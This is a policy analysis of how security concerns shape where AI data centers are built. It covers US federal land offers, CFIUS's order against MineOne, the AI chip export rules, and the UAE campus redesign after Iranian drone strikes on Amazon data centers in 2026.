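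Oak Ridge, the most famous of the four, has dropped out for now. The department offered two parcels there in October 2025, of 95 and 150 acres, and received proposals before the December deadline. In August 2026, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) reported that the department was turning down the proposals to concentrate on leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio. A spokesman said Oak Ridge was still suitable for AI and listed its land, water, transmission and transport routes. The only reason he gave for the decision was the need to focus resources.

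Oak Ridge's small size may have counted against it. Its two parcels together cover about a fifth as much land as the Stargate site in Shackelford County, and one includes part of a national historical park. Nobody mentioned attack, theft or foreign control, so the rejection does not count as a security-driven change.

The department did not include Portsmouth among the four sites it chose in July 2025, but it announced a data center there in March 2026, before naming a partner for Paducah or Savannah River. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in July covered Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River but named no developer for Idaho.

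### Army and Air Force bases

The Army's terms show more clearly what the government can get in return for the use of its land. On November 19, 2026, the Army asked companies to propose power plants and data centers on nine bases, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The bases include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State and Fort Hood in Texas.

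The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids are due by January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army would like a power plant and a data center together but will consider a power plant alone. It will reject proposals for only a data center (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The offer therefore doesn't help developers that hoped to connect to a base's existing electricity supply.

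The developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). This security condition protects the base rather than the data center. A base that needs 40 MW would use 13,440 MWh in 14 days, which would take roughly 950,000 gallons of diesel to generate. A developer with a 1 GW gas plant could instead divert 4% of its output to the base, and would need no stored fuel as long as the pipeline kept working. An attacker could still cut off the base's power by disabling both the grid and the pipeline, so the Army may want some fuel stored on the base as well.

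A large campus would lose little by giving up 4% of its power during a rare emergency. The condition could still affect the design, because the plant must be able to run without the grid and send power to the base through equipment that survives the same emergency. If winning bidders change their plans to meet it, theirs would be among the first American AI projects that a security condition is known to have changed. In early December 2026, the Army was still accepting bids and had not chosen any winners.

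The offer follows earlier rounds under the Strategic Capital Initiative, a program the Army started in February 2026 to bring private money into its bases. *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) described a June request for power plants at seven installations. The same month, *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reported that a call for ideas had drawn 200 proposals. These covered manufacturing and other subjects as well as data centers, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI companies want to build on bases.

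The Air Force made a similar offer in October 2025, covering about 3,100 acres across five bases: Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Arnold in Tennessee, Robins in Georgia and the joint base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. That is about two and a half times the area of the Shackelford County site.

A data center inside a military base is better protected against trespassers and thieves because guards already check visitors and nobody can rent the building next door without the commander's knowledge. But the base could itself be a target in a war, so a site there suits a company that worries more about theft than about attack.

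### Public land without guards

Most federal land has no guards. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, manages huge areas of the West where people hike, graze cattle and drill for gas. By October 2026, the bureau had 35 active cases connected to data centers in six Western states, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *BLM Data Center Tracker* (2026). The conservation group searched the bureau's records of rights-of-way (permissions to use public land for things like roads or power lines) and checked the names of cases and applicants by hand.

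Only 17 of the 35 cases are for data center campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*, a report in a trade publication. Another 13 are proposals for broader AI infrastructure, which leaves five of other kinds. The combined area exceeds 24,000 acres, although EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* notes that this includes an estimate for one case with no recorded acreage. Applications still need approval, and some applicants may never build anything.

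These proposals help separate two benefits of federal land, the site itself and protection. A company on a Bureau of Land Management tract gets space and a federal landlord, but it has to build its own fence and hire its own guards, as it would on a private ranch. The bureau's cases show that companies want federal land even without protection, but not whether they would pay extra for a guarded site.

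### How RAND ranked the sites

An independent comparison of guarded and unguarded sites came from RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), published in March. The researchers assessed 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. They asked where the United States could find enough power for very large AI campuses by 2030, and rated the sites on five categories of characteristics:

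- energy supply
- the energy system
- supporting infrastructure
- environmental factors
- governance and community considerations

Most of the 22 sites showed moderate potential. The highest-ranked were the Stargate campus in Abilene; the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, where the government assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons; and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, which makes the weapons' non-nuclear parts.

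RAND mainly emphasized reusing existing infrastructure. That fits Abilene, which had an early substation. Pantex and Kansas City are working industrial plants with their own roads, utilities and power lines, so they probably benefited for similar reasons.

Physical security is not one of the five categories. The ranking also suggests that guards had little influence, since Abilene, a private campus, did as well as two heavily protected weapons plants. Security would be a poor way to choose among the 17 Energy Department sites, because the department already controls access to most of them. It would matter more in comparing them with the private centers and the retired power plants.

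The omission is reasonable for a study of energy capacity. But the study did not test whether AI belongs on secure land, and a reader who saw two nuclear weapons plants near the top of the ranking could easily take the result as evidence that it does.

None of the top three is among the four sites the Energy Department had picked eight months earlier, either. Pantex and Kansas City are busy with weapons work, so the department may have little room to spare there, while Paducah has thousands of acres it no longer needs. In separate comments to the department, RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* named the Rockport power plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for adding supply, with an estimated 4.2 GW by 2030. It rated Portsmouth, where the department is now pursuing a lease, as having medium potential.

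### Fermi America, next door to Pantex

Fermi America, a private company, is building a giant data center and power campus called Project Matador next to Pantex, one of RAND's top-ranked sites. Former energy secretary Rick Perry co-founded the company with Toby Neugebauer. Pantex is among the best-guarded industrial sites in the country. If AI companies valued such a location highly, Fermi should have had an advantage in finding tenants.

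In December 2025, a prospective tenant ended an agreement to advance Fermi $150 million toward construction. Fermi did not announce its first anchor customer until August 2026, when it was also running short of cash, according to Bleeker (2026), in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO*. The Abilene site, which has no such neighbor, had filled its first eight buildings well before then.

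The same week the customer arrived, Pattanaik (2026), in *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*, reported a framework agreement for the complex. The longer-term plan depends on four nuclear reactors, each able to produce about 1.1 GW. In October, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened a draft environmental review of the reactors for public comment until November 23 (*Fermi America LLC (dba Fermi America); Project Matador*, 2026). The commission had not yet licensed any of them, so they can't supply a tenant that needs power soon.

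Fermi's troubles make it a weak test of whether security attracts tenants. At the end of October, Goldenstein (2026) described a battle between the two founders for control of the company in *Rick Perry booted from board of Fermi data center he created*. A customer might have liked the location and still refused to sign a long lease with a young company that was short of money and had no finished power plant. The case suggests that being next to a guarded site does not make up for those problems.

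The protection may also be worth less than it seems. Pantex's guards work for the weapons plant and would not necessarily respond to a break-in at Fermi. They might notice a suspicious vehicle on a shared road or a drone overhead, which would help both sites. But an accident at the plant could force the data center to evacuate. A better test would compare the rents that two campuses could charge if they had similar power, finances and opening dates, but only one had a guarded neighbor.

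### What officials mean by "national security"

Officials often cite "national security" as a reason to build AI data centers quickly, arguing that the country needs the computing power, perhaps to stay ahead of China. This can also be an argument for placing fewer conditions on a site. But national security can also mean protecting a particular site from attack, theft or foreign control, which may slow the project.

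The July 2025 order uses the phrase "national security" three times. It calls data centers and similar infrastructure essential to national security, and it lets projects that protect national security qualify for faster treatment. The third use sets a limit by requiring agencies to identify financial support in a way that is consistent with the protection of national security. A separate clause on force protection sets a stronger limit, but only for military land. The January order also argued that the country needed more AI infrastructure, and it imposed detailed duties on the companies that would build it.

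In statements about individual projects, officials mostly cite security as a reason to move quickly. NNSA head Brandon Williams said that the Savannah River project would strengthen national security and that working with private companies would let the government move faster. At Paducah, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of winning the AI race and strengthening energy security. When the Energy Department promoted Oak Ridge in 2025, it invoked "Manhattan Project 2.0," but its case for the site rested on the local nuclear industry, infrastructure and expertise. The original Manhattan Project, by contrast, put its distance requirements in writing before it chose Hanford.

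Public statements probably leave out some of the security constraints. An official announcing a $100 billion investment has little reason to discuss background checks, and the security terms of a lease may be confidential. Paducah and Savannah River could end up with strict protection that nobody has described publicly. For now, the most specific public security condition on any of these federal offers is the Army's demand for 14 days of backup power.

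## Government reviews and export rules that stop or change a site

The US government can set security conditions for sites on its own land because it is the landlord. Elsewhere, it has two main legal tools for overriding a developer's preference for cheap, quick power. It can review a foreign company's investment or land purchase in the United States, and it can refuse to license the export of AI chips to a site abroad.

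### How the reviews and licenses work

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, carries out the investment reviews. It was created in 1975 and at first mainly studied foreign investment, according to *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a memo for the Wyoming legislature. A 2018 law extended its authority to some purchases and leases of land near military bases, even when the deal includes no business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles chip licenses.

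| | Foreign-investment review | Chip export license |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The foreign buyer and the seller, often voluntarily | The company shipping the chips |
| What officials examine | The buyer's owners, the equipment, and what is nearby | The destination, the user, the user's parent company and the purpose |
| What they can order | Protective conditions. The President can also block a deal or force a sale | Refusal, or approval with conditions |
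| Time allowed | Usually up to 105 days | 90 days, with pauses |

The 105 days consist of 45 for a first review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the President to decide. Companies can withdraw and refile, which starts the 105 days over. The 90 days for a chip license come from a 1995 executive order, but time spent on some steps, such as talks with a foreign government, doesn't count, so the wait can be much longer.

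Neither a CFIUS review nor chip export licensing has to delay a data center. A developer that files with CFIUS before it builds can wait for the decision and for grid power at the same time. A full 105-day review that left a finished 1 GW campus idle would cost about $1.7 billion, at $500 million a month. A late chip license would cost much less if the seller could send the chips to another customer in the meantime.

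CFIUS has no authority over an American company that uses American money to build next to a military base. It also has little authority over a foreign company that buys empty land far from any sensitive site to build a new data center.

### The order against MineOne

In June 2022, a group of companies called MineOne bought 12.06 acres in a business park in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The land was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which is home to Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Chinese nationals owned most of MineOne's parent company, which was registered in the British Virgin Islands. On the site, MineOne built a cryptocurrency mine, a data center whose specialized computers earn digital currency by performing calculations.

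MineOne did not notify CFIUS, which began investigating after a tip from the public. On May 13, 2024, President Biden prohibited the purchase. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), cited MineOne's foreign ownership, the site's proximity to the base, and specialized equipment, some of it made abroad, that could help with surveillance. It included no allegation that MineOne had spied. CFIUS had considered letting the company keep the site under a security agreement, but concluded that no agreement would be effective and verifiable.

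The order set these deadlines:

- **Immediately:** MineOne had to stay away from the site and its computers, except to carry out the order.
- **Within 7 days:** it had to put controls in place to enforce that ban.
- **Within 90 days, by August 11:** it had to remove all its equipment and everything it had built or improved since the purchase, including underground work.
- **Within 120 days, by September 10:** it had to sell the land.

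CFIUS could extend the last two deadlines. MineOne had to report its progress every week. CFIUS could inspect the site and had 10 business days to object to a buyer.

A Las Vegas Bitcoin miner and a local economic development group then competed for the property, according to CoStar's *Wyoming data center site up for grabs after US bans China-controlled firm*. A filing on CapEdge, a database of company documents, shows that by June 2024 the miner, CleanSpark, had an amended agreement to buy the property if CFIUS approved. The agreement also covered a second property, Campstool, which the President's order did not mention. This suggests that distance from the base mattered as well as Chinese ownership. Being near the base was not enough by itself to prompt the order, because CoStar listed Microsoft among the companies in the same business park and the order applied only to MineOne.

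Such orders are rare. This order was the eighth presidential prohibition in CFIUS's history and the first under the 2018 real estate powers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024).

MineOne is a confirmed case of a security-driven change, with the best grade of evidence. It is relevant to AI because cryptocurrency mines and AI data centers both put large amounts of specialized equipment, often foreign-made, on a site with a large power supply. In either case, an inspector would struggle to show that none of the equipment could be used to spy on a neighbor.

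But MineOne's site was about 1% the size of the Stargate site in Shackelford County and was not built to hold valuable AI models. The government saw the site's computers as a threat to its missiles, whereas the main worry at a frontier AI campus is protecting the computers from outsiders. The case therefore does not show that anyone has moved a frontier campus to make it safer.

The MineOne case shows the danger of building before a review. The order came 23 months after the purchase, when MineOne had finished construction. On a 1 GW AI campus, leaving equipment idle for the 120 days allowed for a sale would cost about $2 billion, not counting the cost of dismantling anything.

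### Later orders and military objections

A single news search in early December 2026 found no later CFIUS order against a data center, but it could have missed one. CFIUS also keeps its cases confidential, and companies can abandon a deal without explaining why. The search did not cover abandoned deals or military objections to AI data centers, either of which may have affected a project.

Lawyers treat foreign involvement as a current risk for American sites. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advised developers to manage that risk throughout a project, because data centers concentrate sensitive data, hold controlled chips, and depend on control systems that an attacker could manipulate. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) described federal regulators as already shaping AI infrastructure. These claims are general and are not evidence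 that a particular project changed.

A military objection can lead to a project being stopped even without a CFIUS order. Fufeng, a Chinese food company, bought 370 acres for a corn mill about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. CFIUS decided in December 2022 that it had no authority over the purchase. In January 2023, the Air Force called the project a significant threat to national security. It could not ban the mill, but the mill depended on the city's cooperation, and the city council abandoned the project in February.

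In May 2023, the US government proposed reviewing foreign property purchases within 100 miles of eight military bases (Stafford, Copp and Hussein, 2023, *US to control land sales to foreigners near 8 military bases*). The eight included Grand Forks and Dyess, a bomber base on the edge of Abilene, where Stargate has its flagship campus. A foreign company buying land near that campus for a data center could therefore face a review that an American company would not.

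### The AI diffusion rule

Export controls can affect many more sites, because developers of nearly every large AI data center outside China want American-designed chips. The most ambitious attempt to use these controls was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI diffusion rule), which BIS issued on January 13, 2025. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on three tiers of countries (Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025).

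Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Japan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips for sites in those countries almost freely. Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. BIS would normally refuse a license for any Tier 3 destination. Tier 2 was everywhere else, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, but also Israel, Singapore, and some members of NATO and the European Union.

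BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Each Tier 2 country had a general allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s. They would need 70 MW at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, which is far less than a large AI campus uses.

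A company that wanted to build more in Tier 2 could apply for a special authorization. For companies based in Tier 1, this came with limits on where they could put their computing power:

- no more than 25% outside Tier 1 countries
- no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country
- for American companies, at least 50% in the United States

Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such location limits in US export regulations.

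The authorization also required significant physical and computer security. Companies based in Tier 2 could seek a separate authorization for each country, with its own caps. The criteria covered the data center's ownership, physical security, supply chain, staff and permitted uses. Operators would have to document their compliance and accept audits.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. An allied company that used the main exception to send weights abroad had to store them in a facility that met three of the rule's security guidelines, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Unlike RAND's security levels, the rule therefore linked a facility's protection to its country and its owner's nationality.

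### How the limits would have worked

An American company with 4 GW of AI computing would have to keep at least 2 GW in the United States, assuming it used the same chips everywhere, so that power was proportional to total processing performance (TPP). It could put up to 1 GW in Tier 2 countries, but only 280 MW in any one of them, so it would need at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full allowance.

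To put 1 GW in the UAE alone, the company would need 14.3 GW worldwide, because 1 GW is 7% of that. At least 7.1 GW would have to be in the United States. It could put 1 GW in Norway with its existing 4 GW, since Norway was in Tier 1.

For a company with 4 GW of capacity, the limit would have ruled out 720 MW of the planned UAE campus. If power there were $10 per MWh cheaper than elsewhere, moving the 720 MW would have added $63 million a year to the company's power bill. Waiting six months longer for power at the other site would have cost $2.2 billion if the chips sat idle, or about $230 million if the company could use them elsewhere. The limits would therefore have cost developers most when alternative sites took longer to get power.

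A company might have tried to avoid its own 7% limit by renting chips from a local firm. But that firm would have had to get its chips under the separate caps for Tier 2 companies, so renting would not have given the company unlimited capacity.

### Withdrawal and the rules in late 2026

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the security guidelines for model weights would have applied from January 2026, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Developers therefore never had to comply with the location limits, though some may have changed their plans because they expected to.

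The rule legally remained in place for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury described companies judging for themselves how risky it was not to comply. Older controls still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company even if its data center was outside China. BIS guidance (2026) let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

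Chinese companies could still rent access to chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

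Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That equals about 760 H100s, which need roughly 1 MW. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. The rule combines the computing of sites that run as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

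The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying American companies. It formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. The table shows how the two rules treat an American company that builds a large data center for its own use.

| Location | Diffusion rule, never enforced | Rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, Norway or Sweden | Almost free, if half its computing stayed in the United States | No license needed because of the country |
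| Malaysia | At most 7% of its computing | No license if the company qualifies, but the exporter must report |
| UAE or Saudi Arabia | At most 7% of its computing in each | License needed |

The effect on sites in Southeast Asia may be large. Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, and many operators had counted on Chinese customers. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, said that projects with mostly Chinese customers could have trouble raising money (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Less than a week after the rule took effect, an unnamed source who had managed a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen."

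On November 24, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related firms over an alleged risk that they would divert chips. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data centers not to host them, rent them space or provide them with services. Any data center that drops one of these firms as a tenant will be changing its operations for security reasons. Malaysia's trade minister had already told operators to follow the new US chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

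### Whether the rules are worth their cost

The main argument for such rules is that developers don't bear all the harm that a badly chosen site can cause, so they have too little reason to pay for protection. A government can give them more reason by refusing to license chips for a site that lacks protection. In the diffusion rule, BIS cited the danger that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks (FR Tracker reproduces its reasoning).

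Location limits also reduce the damage if a host state seizes data centers, which guards and encryption can't prevent. An American company would lose at most 7% of its computing power if a state seized every data center the company had there. But the limits do little against theft, because a 280 MW site can hold the same model weights as a 1 GW site. Security standards for each facility deal with theft more directly.

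Of the preferred destinations in Qu and colleagues' model, the diffusion rule restricted the Arabian Peninsula but left Canada and most of the Nordic countries open. Many developers could therefore have found power abroad without reaching the 7% limit, which weakens the objection that the limits would delay computing capacity by keeping developers out of countries with plenty of power. The delay would have been more serious for a company that had already arranged land and power in the Gulf.

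The harm to relations with allies was more obvious. The rule put some NATO members in the same tier as countries the United States trusted much less, and BIS withdrew it amid protests from industry and foreign partners, according to Morrison Foerster. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, November 2026) proposed global partnerships as a way around America's difficulties in building data centers. Such partnerships are harder to arrange if the partner expects Washington to cap its chip supply.

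Critics also worry that countries refused American chips will turn to China, and that the United States will lose both the construction and the influence. How serious this is depends on whether Chinese suppliers can make enough good chips for export. BIS tried to discourage the switch when it withdrew the diffusion rule, warning that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened a different restriction that January, moving some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

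The November 2026 rule avoids much of the conflict with allies because it focuses on Chinese customers and a short list of countries. But it drops most of the diffusion rule's protection for model weights, including the control on exporting them. BIS can still write security conditions into individual licenses, as it could for a campus in the UAE. But a qualifying American company that builds in Malaysia for its own use needs no license for its chips, so BIS can't impose such conditions through one.

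## The Gulf: cheap power, fast approval and the 2026 attacks

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia depend on Washington for AI chips and lie within range of Iranian drones and missiles. Developers chose sites there anyway, and most of the large developers have stayed since Iran began striking data centers in March 2026.

### Why developers went there

Gulf governments had been planning for AI for years. The UAE published an AI strategy in 2017 and set up G42, its leading AI company, a year later, according to *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* in Tom's Hardware. Qatar and Saudi Arabia followed with strategies in 2019 and 2020. In these countries the state can arrange electricity, land, planning permission and money under one plan. An American developer usually has to deal with a utility, a county board, a state regulator and lenders,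 and any of them can hold up the project.

In April 2026, a month after the first attacks, Deutsche Bank strategist Adrian Cox published a ranking of the most attractive places to develop data centers. Saudi Arabia and the UAE came third and fourth, behind Virginia and Texas.

Before the war, industrial power in the Gulf was cheaper than in parts of Europe but more expensive than the American average. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* put the prewar Gulf price at around $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, against $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. The Gulf price, equal to $110 per MWh, is about a third higher than the average American price in Epoch AI's cost model. At full load, a 1 GW campus would pay $233 million more a year in the Gulf. A campus with state backing may get a better deal than an ordinary factory, but an American company probably still had more to gain from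 the Gulf's speed and capital than from its electricity prices.

President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, added up the announced projects in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* and found that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for 8 to 10 GW of AI computing. Far less was under construction. The research firm DC Byte counted 233 data centers in the Gulf and 2 GW of capacity in development, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). When the war began, governments could still have moved most of the planned capacity.

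### The UAE agreement

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the presidents of both countries helped unveil on May 15, 2025. Under the official plan, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles and operate them with American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power. The site is more than five times the area of the Stargate site in Shackelford County. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

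The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI and Oracle as partners. The announcement emphasized that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that far and back through fiber, so the campus would suit inference for users across Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but proximity to users is not a reason to train models there.

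The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was already a founding partner in Stargate.

The clearest official objection before the war was the AI diffusion rule, with its 7% limit on the computing an American company could put in the UAE. The government announced the rule's withdrawal two days before the presidents unveiled the campus. RAND warned of a different problem, that host countries' intelligence services could steal model weights.

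The agreement dealt with some of these concerns much better than others.

| Concern | What the UAE offered | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips passed on to China | Strict measures against diversion, and an end to AI ties with China | How the United States would check |
| Hostile customers renting computing power | Capacity reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers, with stricter identity checks | How strict the approvals would be |
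| Pressure from the host state | Emirati investment in American sites, which the UAE could lose in a dispute | The campus would still be under Emirati law |
| Drones and missiles | The announcement's paragraph on safeguards does not mention them | Who would defend the campus, and who would pay |

In 2026, the Trump administration eased export limits so that certain companies, including G42, could buy advanced AI chips without seeking approval for each purchase, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). This allows the campus to be filled with chips faster, but it also gives American officials fewer opportunities to attach new security conditions.

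### The attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing on Gulf countries that host American forces. Its targets soon included Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

- **March 1:** At about 4:30 p.m. in Dubai, "objects" struck an AWS site in the UAE and started a fire. Firefighters cut off the site's power and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A second UAE site shut down the same day after a small fire.
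- **March 2:** Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two UAE sites, and that another had damaged a Bahrain site by landing near it. It warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).
- **Later in March:** Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again, as Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported.
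- **July:** Iran said that it had fired missiles at two Amazon data centers in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to both.
- **September 15:** Amazon said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

Reuters called the first UAE strike the earliest known case of military action disrupting a data center run by a major American technology company.

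The strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services in the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages worldwide. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* reported that computing, storage and database services failed for some customers, and that Amazon urged them to move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia Pacific region.

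Much of the harm came from fire, water and lost power. CRN cited a report that one UAE site had more than a dozen server racks out of action and over an inch of water on the floor. A gigawatt campus with liquid-cooled chips could be at least as sensitive to a burst pipe or a failed transformer, so a drone could shut it down without destroying the building.

Six months later, the damage looked much worse. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that customers had permanently lost any data they kept only in Bahrain or in one of Amazon's three UAE zones. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or by copying the data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update on restoring services in the coming months.

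Amazon had designed its service to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three zones, which are within 100 km of one another and have separate power and network connections. If a flood or an equipment fault stops one zone, the others can take over. The design could not cope when Iran damaged several zones in the same region. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes the same point about the limits of nearby backups. Customers with copies in another country fared much better.

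In March, DC Byte noted that the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers and had not exposed systemic weaknesses. That was reassuring for the industry as a whole but of little use to a customer whose data was all in Bahrain.

### The threat to the Abu Dhabi campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be next. It showed a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, according to CSIS. The list included facilities of Nvidia and Oracle, both partners in Stargate UAE.

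Two people told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi city. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war. The campus's exact location had not been public, but a 10-square-mile building site could not realistically be hidden from satellites. The base may bring better air defense to the area, but it also gives Iran a reason to fire in that direction, and a missile aimed at the base could hit a data hall instead.

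Iran's stated motive makes it harder to protect data centers by moving them away from the base. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. CSIS stated that AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations, and that Gulf governments had no meaningful say in this. If Iran treats an American cloud company as part of the war effort, that company's data centers are targets anywhere in the region.

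CSIS also asked whether close ties to Washington had drawn the attacks. Iran struck Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely than the UAE, which had gone furthest in working with the United States and Israel. This pattern fits that explanation, although Iran might have attacked the UAE for its bases and ports even without an AI agreement. The 2025 agreement reduced the risk of theft by cutting ties with China and reserving the computers for American companies. If CSIS is right, it also made the campus a better target for Iran by making it more clearly American.

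### The redesign

On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus because of the war. Reuters cited six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who had been briefed on the discussions. All six said a revision was under way, but each detail came from fewer of them.

| Reported change | Sources | How firm it sounded |
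|---|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the UAE instead of one campus | 4 | Likely |
| The 1 GW first phase continues, with changes against air attack | 2 | Expected |
| Interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming | 3 | Being added to the design |
| Some facilities underground | 4 | Under consideration |
| The most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains | 2 | Under consideration |
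| Blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling | 1 | Likely |

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review to meet the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Both statements are consistent with the sources' account, because the first phase could stay on schedule while officials revise the plans for the other 4 GW. Reuters could not learn how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing.

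Some later coverage made the split sound more settled than it was. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) presented it as a decision, although the only source it cited was Reuters. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) kept the Reuters caveats and added that Dubai was considering underground construction for its new main airport. The airport report gives the Reuters account some indirect support, since it suggests that Emirati planners were rethinking large projects in general.

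The evidence for a security-driven change is a press report that cites well-placed sources, without official confirmation. It is good evidence that officials reviewed the layout because of the attacks, but weaker evidence that they have chosen a new one. If they build the remaining 4 GW at other sites, it will be the largest known case of security concerns changing where an AI data center is built.

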